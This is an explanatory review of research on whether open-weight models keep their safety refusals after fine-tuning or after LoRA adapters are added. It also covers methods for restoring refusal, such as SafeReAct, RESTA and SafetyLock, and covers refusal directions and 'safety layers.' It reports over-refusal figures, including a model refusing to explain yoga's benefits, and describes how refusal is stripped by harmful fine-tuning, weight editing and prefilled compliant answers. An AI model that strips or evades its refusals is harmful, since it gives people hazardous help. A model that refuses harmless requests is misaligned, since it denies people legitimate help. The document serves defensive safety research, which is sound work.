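# Whether safety refusals in open-weight models survive fine-tuning and add-on modules

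## What refusal is and how an add-on module can change it

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Before publishing such a model, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests, a behaviour researchers call refusal. People who download the model often alter it by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new examples) or by loading a module (a separately distributed add-on, often made by a stranger, that changes how the model behaves). Either step can leave the model answering requests it used to decline, sometimes by design and sometimes as a side effect that nobody checked for.

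Some researchers load another module to restore refusal, some repair a module before anyone loads it, and some train the model before release so that refusal survives later changes. All of these remedies rest on assumptions about how refusal gets into a model and what a module does to it.

### How refusal gets into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by picking one, appending it and repeating. Pretraining sets these probabilities from a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues documents well but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it on examples of the behaviour they want. Most refusal comes from this later stage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight reasoning models, reports that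 OpenAI taught the models to refuse during post-training and separately filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining text. Filtering aims to keep knowledge out of the model, while refusal training leaves any knowledge the model has in place and changes how it responds to requests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs a harmful prompt x with a written refusal y, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the weights to make this loss smaller:

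loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the model's probability for the next token of the refusal, given the prompt and the refusal tokens before it. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the refusal. The formula is not specific to safety, so training with the same loss but a different y can teach a model to solve equations.

A model trained only on refusals would also decline harmless requests, a fault researchers call over-refusal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe this problem in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, having run into it while teaching a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse. When general examples made up 10.6% of the training mix, the model refused half of 34 harmless test requests. When they made up about 48%, and the mix included more examples of helpful answers, it refused 11.8%.

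Preference training starts from two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes both from the model's own output, with a refusal as the better answer and an unsafe reply as the worse. In one such run, Menezes and colleagues got near-perfect scores on the training pairs, but the model then refused none of 16 harmful prompts outside the training set. This can happen because the training score compares two finished texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when it writes freely. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a scorer rewards the good ones.

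OLMo 3, an open-weight family whose developers also published the intermediate versions, gives a rough idea of what each training stage contributes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the 7-billion-parameter model the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and had another language model judge the answers. They measured the attack success rate, a common term for the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated scorer. The term is used even when the test involves no attack. In the instruction-tuned line, the rate fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during preference training, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the safety data behind such a drop can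 be a small part of the training mix. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the OLMo 3 mix as 2.1 million supervised examples and 150 thousand preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in it, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, or about 0.5% and 1.5%.

The 39.0% means that a pretrained model does not comply with everything. But an answer that gives no harmful help is not necessarily a refusal, since a pretrained model may just go off topic. Latif and colleagues similarly do not count missing answers as refusals. The figure also depends on later training. OLMo 3 versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning ranged from 10.3%, where the objective was following instructions, to 55.7%, where it was general.

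### Why the holder of the weights can change it

Refusal is encoded in a model's ordinary weights, with no separate part of the file that a developer could lock. Even the "safety layers" where some studies locate it consist of ordinary weights. Fine-tuning moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the new examples. That loss usually has no term for keeping old refusals, so they survive only to the extent that the new training leaves them intact. They may be easy to disturb. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes earlier work suggesting that refusal training mainly constrains the first few tokens of an answer.

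A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, replace the model or close an account. It loses these controls over any copy that others run once it publishes the weights. OpenAI writes in its model card that after release it cannot add mitigations or revoke access, and that the people who build on the models will make their own decisions about safety.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when no one intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an early open-weight chat model from Meta, on ordinary instruction data. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions, and the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 16.1% after. With two other harmless datasets, the share rose to 12.1% and 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that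 either the model forgets its earlier training or being helpful conflicts with being harmless.

Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data only partly preserved refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the rate still reached about 20% when they added refusal examples.

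### What an adapter does to the weights

In those Llama experiments the fine-tuning updated every weight, which produces a new file as large as the old one. The modules that people share are most often adapters, and adapters are far smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the kind now in general use; the name stands for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The method freezes W and learns a correction to it:

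W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves it alone.
- A is a learned matrix with r rows and k columns.
- B is a learned matrix with d rows and r columns.
- r is the rank, a number much smaller than d or k.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction.
- W′ is the matrix that the model in effect uses once the adapter is in place.

A reduces the input x to r numbers, B maps those numbers to the d outputs, and α/r scales the result. B is zero when training starts, so W′ equals W and the adapter has no effect. Any effect it later has on refusal comes from the changes training makes to A and B.

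A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 4096 numbers for A and 4096 × 16 for B, a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. Adapters are even smaller relative to the model when they have a lower rank or cover only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

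The 0.8% refers to file size, which is a poor guide to how much an adapter changes. The product BA has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, like W, so it can alter all 16.8 million entries, and the formula doesn't limit the size of those changes. The low rank restricts their pattern, so that for any input, the correction to the output lies in the same space of at most 16 dimensions. Such a correction can still undo refusal training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that the model refused only 5 of 520 harmful prompts when fitted with an adapter.

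An adapter with a harmless purpose can also leave refusal intact. Li and colleagues trained adapters for two small instruction-tuned models on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and tested each model on 100 harmful prompts. Qwen3-4B refused all of them before training and 99% afterwards, while Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%. These results seem to conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and scorers and differed in whether training could change every weight, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Li and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which can count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. The amount of refusal lost to harmless fine-tuning clearly varies, and researchers have since run one benchmark on 21 open-weight models.

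### Loading a module and merging it

There are two ways to use an adapter. Loading keeps it separate: the software computes Wx and (α/r)BAx each time and adds them. Merging computes W′ once and saves it in place of W, after which nobody needs the adapter file. The two give the same function because matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

(W + (α/r)BA)x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Each adapted matrix therefore gives the same output for the same input, whether the adapter is merged or loaded separately. Every later layer then also receives the same input, so the final token probabilities are the same. Merging avoids the extra computation, and anyone who still has the adapter can subtract the correction to get W back. A loaded adapter is easier to swap for another.

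This equality is exact in theory, but computers round the results. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values are roughly 0.4% to 0.8% apart. The original weights are already BF16 values, so a correction smaller than half the gap disappears when someone merges the module into the weights and saves them in that format. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a released model in which the relative change to the adapted weights was only about 0.003%, and notes that rounding removes a larger share of smaller updates.

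Measurements of how much merging an adapter changes a model disagree somewhat, mostly because they use different standards for sameness. *BYOD* (2026) reports that average accuracy over nine factual tasks fell by 0.4 points after an adapter was merged into a Llama model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used a stricter test, which required the loaded and merged versions to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and stay within 0.02 of each other on three summary rates. Only 3 of 51 trained models passed, with agreement between 92.4% and 99.1%. Neither experiment measured refusal, but a good result for a loaded safety module may not carry over to a merged copy, especially if the person merging it also compresses the model into a lower-precision number format.

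Merging also makes an adapter harder for later users to examine. An adapter loaded separately is its own file, which users can inspect or leave out. Once it is merged, its changes are part of the model's weights, and a user without the original model has nothing to compare those weights with.

### Three situations and who controls them

A refusal rate measured with a module in place means little without the model's rate before the module was added. Qwen3-4B refused all harmful prompts without an adapter and 99% with a harmless one, so its refusal survived the adapter. The Brazilian-Portuguese model refused only about 1% to 3% without an adapter and 97.2% of 218 prompts with a safety adapter, so the adapter supplied nearly all of its refusal.

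The effect of a module that weakens refusal is the drop in the model's refusal rate after the module is added, and the starting rate depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues found that, before they added any module, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of one set of harmful prompts and at most 2% of another set, which consisted of jailbreak prompts. A very low refusal rate on the jailbreak set with a module in place would therefore not be evidence that the module had weakened refusal.

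A stripped model is one that used to refuse and has largely stopped after further training or editing. Suppose the stripping changed W to W + E. Loading a module meant to restore refusal then gives W + E + (α/r)BA. E is still present, so the module can only offset its effects. If the publisher trained the module on the original W, then A and B were trained without E, and whether they still work on the stripped model has to be tested.

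If a pretrained model never learned to refuse, what it refuses depends only on the module and any reluctance left over from pretraining. The Brazilian-Portuguese model comes close to this case, though it had already been instruction-tuned. With its adapter, it refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. Menezes and colleagues also read the six replies that their automatic check had not counted as refusals, and found only one real failure to refuse. These results are good evidence that an adapter can teach a small model to refuse, but weak evidence about stripped models, which have been actively changed to refuse less.

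Four parties have a hand in each case, and their powers differ.

| | Refusing model, weakening module | Stripped model, restoring module | Pretrained model that never refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains refusal, and can harden it only before release | Trained the original refusal, but has no hold over the stripped copy | Leaves refusal to others |
| Module publisher | Chooses the training data, and may weaken refusal unknowingly | Designs the repair, often without access to the stripped copy | Determines what the model refuses |
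| Module host | Can test, label or remove the module | Can offer the module, but cannot make anyone load it | Can test the module on the base models it names |
| Person running the model | Chooses whether to load the module | Chooses whether to load it, and can unload it | Chooses whether the model refuses at all |

Only the host could check a module on behalf of many users at once. But according to Li and colleagues, people share adapters on open platforms without institutional review, and an adapter's weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. The host also cannot know what a module will be combined with, because the person running the model later picks the base model, the number format and any other modules to load alongside it.

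A module that restores refusals can therefore help a business that wants its model to refuse, but it will not stop someone who wants the refusals gone, because that person will not load it. The developer can rely only on safeguards built in before release to hinder that person.

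## Adding a safety adapter to a model that has stopped refusing

If a business has downloaded a fine-tuned model that does its job well but answers harmful requests, it could load an adapter to restore refusals. The adapter's developer can train it on the original model, which still refuses, or on the altered copy. Training on the original might produce one adapter that works on every copy derived from it, while training on an altered copy has to be repeated for each new copy but can address the specific problems in each.

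The difficulty of the repair also depends on whether the later training destroyed the mechanism that makes the model refuse. If it did, the adapter has to replace that mechanism. If the mechanism is still there but something else overrides it, a small correction might be enough.

### Evidence that refusal is masked

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that later training masks a model's refusal mechanism without removing it. They mainly studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The models refused less reliably after training on reasoning, medical or financial material. None had been trained on harmful examples to strip out its refusals.

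The first evidence comes from prompting. Li, Si and colleagues tried three ways of adding safety reminders or demonstrations to the prompts of two models. DeepSeek had made these models by training Llama 8B and Qwen 7B on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The most effective method cut harmful answers on the AdvBench test set from 29% to 1% in both models. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, it cut them from 33% to 17% in one model and from 45% to 23% in the other. Prompting did not change the weights, so both models could already produce safer answers. *R1-Act* (2025) similarly describes a prompt that explicitly calls on a reasoning model's safety knowledge and substantially reduces unsafe behaviour.

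This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that follows instructions may simply be following an instruction to be safe, which wouldn't require any surviving refusal mechanism. With the most effective method, the prompts also lowered both models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 11 points. This trade-off led Li, Si and colleagues to suspect that reasoning and refusal compete inside the model.

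To test this, they estimated each neuron's importance from the size of its weights and inputs, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. They then switched off the neurons that ranked high for reasoning but not for safety. Both models then gave clearly fewer harmful answers, while switching off a random 20% of neurons made little difference.

The experiment fits the masking account, but other explanations are possible. A model with damaged reasoning may give less harmful answers because its answers are worse in general. Random pruning controls for general damage, but not for damage specific to the model's ability to work out a detailed reply. The benchmarks were also not fully independent of the method, because Li, Si and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds using JailbreakBench results and built the safety data from AdvBench.

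It is also unclear exactly what is masked. Li, Si and colleagues say that the R1-distilled models did not start from models with safety training, so any refusal hidden in them must come from pretraining or from the reasoning data. OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model made from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and a financial model made from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 are clearer cases because both started from models that already refused. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also summarises some earlier work suggesting that a model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

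### Training the adapter on the altered copy

SafeReAct, the repair method from Li, Si and colleagues, uses the pruned model as a teacher. It gives the pruned model a harmful prompt followed by a one-sentence reminder not to produce harmful content, and records the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). It gives the altered model the same prompt without the reminder, and trains small adapters to move that model's activations towards the teacher's.

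A second term keeps the model's skills in place. On ordinary task prompts, the activations should stay close to what they were before the adapters went in. The losses are:

L_align = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(harmful prompt) − hᵢ,pruned(harmful prompt + reminder)‖

L_retain = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(task prompt) − hᵢ,before(task prompt)‖

L = c[(1 − t/2T) L_align + (t/2T) L_retain]

Here hᵢ is the activations at layer i with the adapters in place, t is the training step, T is the total number of steps and c is a constant. All the weight is on matching the teacher at first, but the two terms count equally by the last step. The sums run over every fifth layer, the adapters have rank 16, and training takes 300 steps on a single GPU. Nobody has to write refusals for the model to copy, which Li, Si and colleagues think helps because refusals in an unfamiliar style are harder for a model to learn.

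Llama-3-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful, judged the answers. The table gives results before and after SafeReAct.

| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | GSM8K: 88% → 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | GSM8K: 92% → 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | GSM8K: 94% → 94% |
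| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | GSM8K: 93% → 91% |
| Medical Llama 3 8B | 66% → 6% | – | MedQA: 77% → 74% |
| Financial Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 3% | 16% → 2% | – |

Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models improved by similar amounts. Over-refusal stayed low in the models checked, with stock refusal phrases appearing in at most 4% of answers to harmless prompts. For comparison, Li, Si and colleagues also trained adapters on SafeChain, a set of more than 50,000 harmful prompts with safe, reasoned answers. After that training, the R1-distilled Llama model gave harmful answers to 27% of JailbreakBench prompts, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 88% to 63%.

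Li, Si and colleagues did not repeat the runs, but drops this large in every model are unlikely to be chance. They are good evidence that a lightweight adapter can restore refusal to models weakened by harmless training, at least on benchmark requests. They are much weaker evidence that the training had only masked refusal, because an adapter can also install refusal where there was almost none to uncover, as with the Brazilian-Portuguese model. Li, Si and colleagues also did not try SafeReAct on a model trained on harmful examples to stop refusing, which might have damaged the original mechanism more.

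### Using curvature to protect the task

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar view of what fine-tuning does, using a different method. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and this weakened the safety of these models too. The main experiments used adapters for fine-tuning, and the repair changes the numbers in the existing task adapter instead of adding a second one.

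The aim is to make harmful text less likely without making the task answers much worse:

maximise L_harm(θ), subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_tuned) + ε

θ stands for the adapter's numbers, θ_tuned for their values after fine-tuning, and ε for the small rise in task loss that the method tolerates. Each update moves in the direction

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

The gradient ∇L_harm points in the direction in which the loss on harmful text rises fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H shortens the step in directions where the task loss curves sharply and lengthens it where the curvature is slight. If the gradient is 1 in each of two directions and the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the step is 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second. The method then scales down the whole step.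 Computing H exactly would take too much compute, so Bach and colleagues approximate its inverse from a few trial steps.

Fine-tuning had raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers on 382 AdvBench prompts from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful rate fell from 24.7% to 1.5%. The repair worked less well after fine-tuning that had changed every weight. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rate fell from 42.0% to 10.5%, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 52.0% to 22.5%.

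The repair was less effective when an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The repaired Llama-3.1-8B then completed harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% for the original model. A model that gives harmful answers to only 3.0% of plain requests can therefore still be easy to push into complying.

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing the structure behind refusal. As evidence, they correlated each model's loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. For harmful content, the correlation was above 0.99 when they fine-tuned with adapters and between 0.85 and 0.99 when they changed every weight. For ordinary instruction data, it ranged from about −0.06 to 0.55.

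A high correlation doesn't show that the model still refuses, however. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would remain exactly 1, however often the model now complied. In the adapter experiments, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was still 0.995 after its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. The model still ranked harmful texts by likelihood in much the same order, which is different from refusing them. A higher loss on harmful text doesn't ensure refusal either. In Bach and colleagues' comparison with other methods, one of those methods raised this loss the most, yet the model still gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts.

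It is therefore still unclear whether fine-tuning masks refusal or erases it. The SafeReAct pruning experiment is the best evidence for masking, but it concerns training on harmless data. Training on harmful examples targets refusal directly, so there is less reason to expect the refusal mechanism to survive intact.

### Why a fixed patch may not carry over

SafeReAct and the curvature method both fit their corrections to each copy they repair. Training one safety adapter on the original model and sharing it with everyone would take less work. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, describe refusal-trained adapters as "plug-and-play" safety patches. They trained the adapters on instruction-tuned models that still had their refusal training, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusal) paired with safe answers.

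The adapters cut the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test set from 40.05% to 7.80% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.30% to 0.45% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 54.48 to 53.49. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on the same safety data, attacks almost never succeeded, but the MMLU score fell to 9.34.

Mou and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. A weight matrix responds most strongly to certain directions in its input. The safety adapter's strongest directions were nearly at right angles to those of the original matrix, with similarities typically below 0.1. When every weight was trained instead, similarities were generally above 0.4. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere less, which would explain why the adapter leaves other skills alone. But the comparison is with the original matrix W, so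 it doesn't show how the adapter will behave on a stripped copy, W + E. Mou and colleagues used "plug-and-play" to mean adding patches over successive rounds of safety training, and did not test a stripped model.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt when its refusal score is above zero, and the original model scores +3. Stripping out its refusals lowers the score by 4, to −1. A safety adapter trained on the original model raises that model's score by 2, to +5. If that effect carried over to the stripped model, its score would rise from −1 to +1 and it would refuse.

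But suppose the adapter adds twice the strength of an internal signal, and stripping has weakened that signal from 1 to 0.25. The adapter now adds only 0.5, so the stripped model scores −0.5 and still complies. An adapter trained on the stripped model would not have this problem. The training loss would stay high as long as the model complied, so training could keep strengthening the adapter until it added the full 4 and brought the score back to +3.

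A module does not necessarily have the same effect on an altered base model. In each layer, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx regardless of changes to W, so the same input x gets the same correction. But x comes from earlier layers, which may have changed when refusals were removed, and later layers may respond differently to the correction. An adapter trained on a model that already refuses may also learn little, because the loss on refusals is low from the start.

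An earlier method, RESTA, relies on carry-over quite openly. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, took the original model's weights and subtracted those of a copy without its refusal training. They called the difference δ a safety vector. They assumed that harmless fine-tuning adds a useful task change to the weights and also subtracts some multiple λ of δ. Adding γδ back gives

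θ_repaired = θ_original + task change − (λ − γ)δ

If γ equals λ, the damage cancels. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, including code, maths and instructions in three languages. They used one fixed vector for copies fine-tuned with adapters and another for copies in which every weight had changed. Average harmfulness fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in the first group and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the second. This is strong evidence that a safety vector carries over to models fine-tuned on harmless data. But the cancellation depends on the damage lying along δ, and removing refusals by another method may move the weights in a different direction.

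*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between using one fixed patch and training a new one for every copy. The researchers train one safety adapter per model family, then adjust its strength for each target model. They train it on a deliberately weakened copy, with the original model as teacher, so the adapter has a real loss of refusal to correct. For each new target, they freeze the adapter and use a few examples to fit one multiplier per selected layer. In the invented example, a multiplier of 3 would raise the adapter's contribution from an ineffective 0.5 to 1.5 and bring the stripped model to +0.5. A multiplier can't help if the adapter pushes in the wrong direction.

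Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on models whose safety had been weakened by training on harmless tasks. It lowered the attack success rate by 11.48 points on average. The rate fell by 26 points in one Qwen2.5-1.5B copy, but by only 2.79 to 7.74 points in the four Llama-3-8B copies.

A safety adapter can also transfer between different models if it is translated for the new one. *Command-V* (2025) reports porting a refusal adapter from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, which cut the attack success rate from 36.85% to 20.40%. Training directly on the larger model lowered it only to 28.55%. Both models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the result does not show whether a ported adapter would work on a model whose refusals have been removed.

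### Direct tests on stripped copies

No one appears to have published an experiment that loads a refusal adapter trained on the original model, unchanged, onto a copy whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning on harmful examples. Two similar methods have been tested, and their results support different conclusions.

The more encouraging one is SafetyLock, introduced in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024). It finds directions in the original model's activations that are associated with safe answers, then adds them to a fine-tuned copy's activations as it runs. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, write that SafetyLock's developers reported a drop in harmful answers from about 60% to below 1% on models fine-tuned with toxic data. If that result holds generally, a fixed correction can work on a model that has stopped refusing, and the risk in the invented example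 doesn't always materialise.

Han and Takahashi tested this on models that other people had published. They computed a rank-1 adapter from the original instruction-tuned model's activations, without training, and loaded the same adapter onto many altered copies of that model. They scored each copy from 0 to 100 on resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. Across eight altered copies of Llama-3.2-1B, most of them made for ordinary purposes, the adapter raised the average score for resisting harmful requests from 50.9 to 59.3, compared with 55.8 for the original model. SafetyLock and RESTA raised the same average by 5.8 and 5.9 points, but SafetyLock also lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 13.8 points.

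Six of the copies in the wider study had undergone harmful training or had their refusal deliberately weakened. The table shows how far each copy's four-part average was below the original model's, and how much the adapter changed that average.

| Copy | What its maker did | Points below the original | Change with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Edited refusal out of the weights | 1.3 | +1.1 |
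| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained on harmful data | 6.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removed refusal with an adapter | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained on harmful data | 17.5 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Edited refusal out | 4.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Weakened refusal with an adapter | 3.8 | +2.0 |

These averages are a poor measure of refusal alone. For the Qwen3-1.7B copy, resistance to harmful requests rose by 4.6 points, but acceptance of harmless ones fell by 4.2, so the average hardly changed. The edited Llama-3.2-1B scored only 1.9 points below the original for resisting harmful requests, so by this test it had little lost refusal to restore. One likely reason is that Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Without that prompt, a model stripped of its refusals may behave quite differently.

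The scoring was also noisy. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. On the smaller models, using a single judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss, so changes of one or two points mean little. The clearest result came from the Llama-3.1-8B copy trained on harmful data, where the adapter recovered about a third of a large safety gap. That looks like partial carry-over, but it comes from only one model.

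Han and Takahashi also checked whether they could predict how well the patch would work on a copy by comparing the copy's internal direction associated with refusal to the original model's. Among the Llama-3.2-1B copies, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but did not reliably predict the benefit. The copy at 0.18 gained 6.5 points on the four-part average, while one at 0.98 lost 1.8. For now, anyone who wants to use a ready-made patch has to load it onto their copy and measure refusal before and after.

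## Protecting the layers where refusal seems to sit

A business would have less need for a safety adapter if it could fine-tune a model without losing refusal. One way to attempt this is to find the part of the model that produces refusal and leave it unchanged during training. There is fairly good evidence that such a part exists, but the results of the most direct test so far, from October 2026, mostly suggest that protecting it does not protect refusal.

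### Evidence that refusal has a location

Researchers usually number a model's layers from 0 and call a layer's activations its hidden state. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated one by subtraction:

refusal direction = average hidden state on harmful prompts − average hidden state on harmless prompts

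"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Cancelling one direction in a model's internal activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the direction changed the behaviour both ways.

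Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises research showing that many directions can control refusal, and that recognising harm and refusing involve separate directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and refusing for lack of ability.

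Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for particular layers in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They compared the hidden states of pairs of prompts, either two harmless ones or one harmless and one harmful. The results for the two kinds of pair differed clearly in the middle layers. To find the edges of this band, they strengthened the weights in candidate layers and checked whether the model refused more harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Baek's seminar slides of the same title list the resulting bands, including layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layers 11 to 15 of Phi-3-mini.

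Li, Yao and colleagues turned this into a defence that freezes the safety layers during fine-tuning. Training normally changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The defence sets the gradient to zero in the safety layers during fine-tuning, so only the other layers' weights change. Li, Yao and colleagues report that this preserved much of the model's safety.

The exact edges of these bands are less certain than their rough position. *Surgery* (2026) compares several ways of finding important layers and reports that their results are largely consistent, with early and middle layers mattering most. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found the gap in the middle layers on all ten of their datasets but could not reproduce the step that sets the edges.

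Li, Su and colleagues also tested three methods for finding individual weights or neurons, running each on ten sets of harmful prompts. They then divided the number of components found with every set by the number found with at least one. A stable region would give 1. Most results were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell to 0.37 or lower once components that also mattered for harmless prompts were excluded. The measure is strict, because a component has to turn up all ten times to count, but the results still suggest that the "safety region" depends partly on the prompts used to find it.

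The location can also depend on the type of model. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* places many of the safety-critical weights in the middle layers of ordinary models, but in the late layers of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

### Stripped models still separate harmful prompts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether a location like this can support a defence. They took six instruction-tuned models from four families and trained adapters for them on up to 100 harmful examples. With 100 examples, every model went from refusing at least 0.91 of harmful test prompts to refusing at most 0.06. (These figures are shares, so 0.91 means 91%.)

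They first checked whether the stripped models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. For this they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state h and computes a score:

score = w · h + b

Lee and colleagues fitted w and b on the original model, then applied the same probe to the stripped copy. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ordering. Across the six stripped models, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995.

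Most of the ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones comes from pretraining, so finding it in a model that now answers harmful requests is weak evidence that refusal training survived in any form. Three pretrained models that had never had safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944 with probes of their own, while their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.946 to 0.976. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, with no language model, reached 0.834 to 0.846.

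This seems to conflict with the work on safety layers. *Panacea* (2025) notes that Li, Yao and colleagues saw no noticeable gap between the two kinds of prompt pair in pretrained Llama models, which suggested that safety training had created the gap. The results probably differ because Li, Yao and colleagues compared whole hidden states, while a trained probe can pick out a small difference that has little effect on overall similarity.

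A probe's AUROC can also stay high when its scores shift so far that the original cut-off no longer works. Suppose harmful prompts score +2 and harmless ones −2, and the probe labels anything above zero as harmful. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful prompts score −1 and the harmless ones −5. The AUROC is still perfect because harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the probe now labels everything harmless. Something similar happened in the stripped models, where the probe with its original cut-off was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements.

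Lee and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing a new cut-off using only harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the probe's average accuracy on new prompts from 0.602 to 0.713. The adjusted probe might eventually be useful for a separate warning system, but it doesn't make the model refuse.

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, had already found a related problem in Llama-2-7B-chat. Over half of the model's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, could separate harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, but that accuracy was a poor guide to which parts refusal depended on.

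### Finding the recovery point with activation patching

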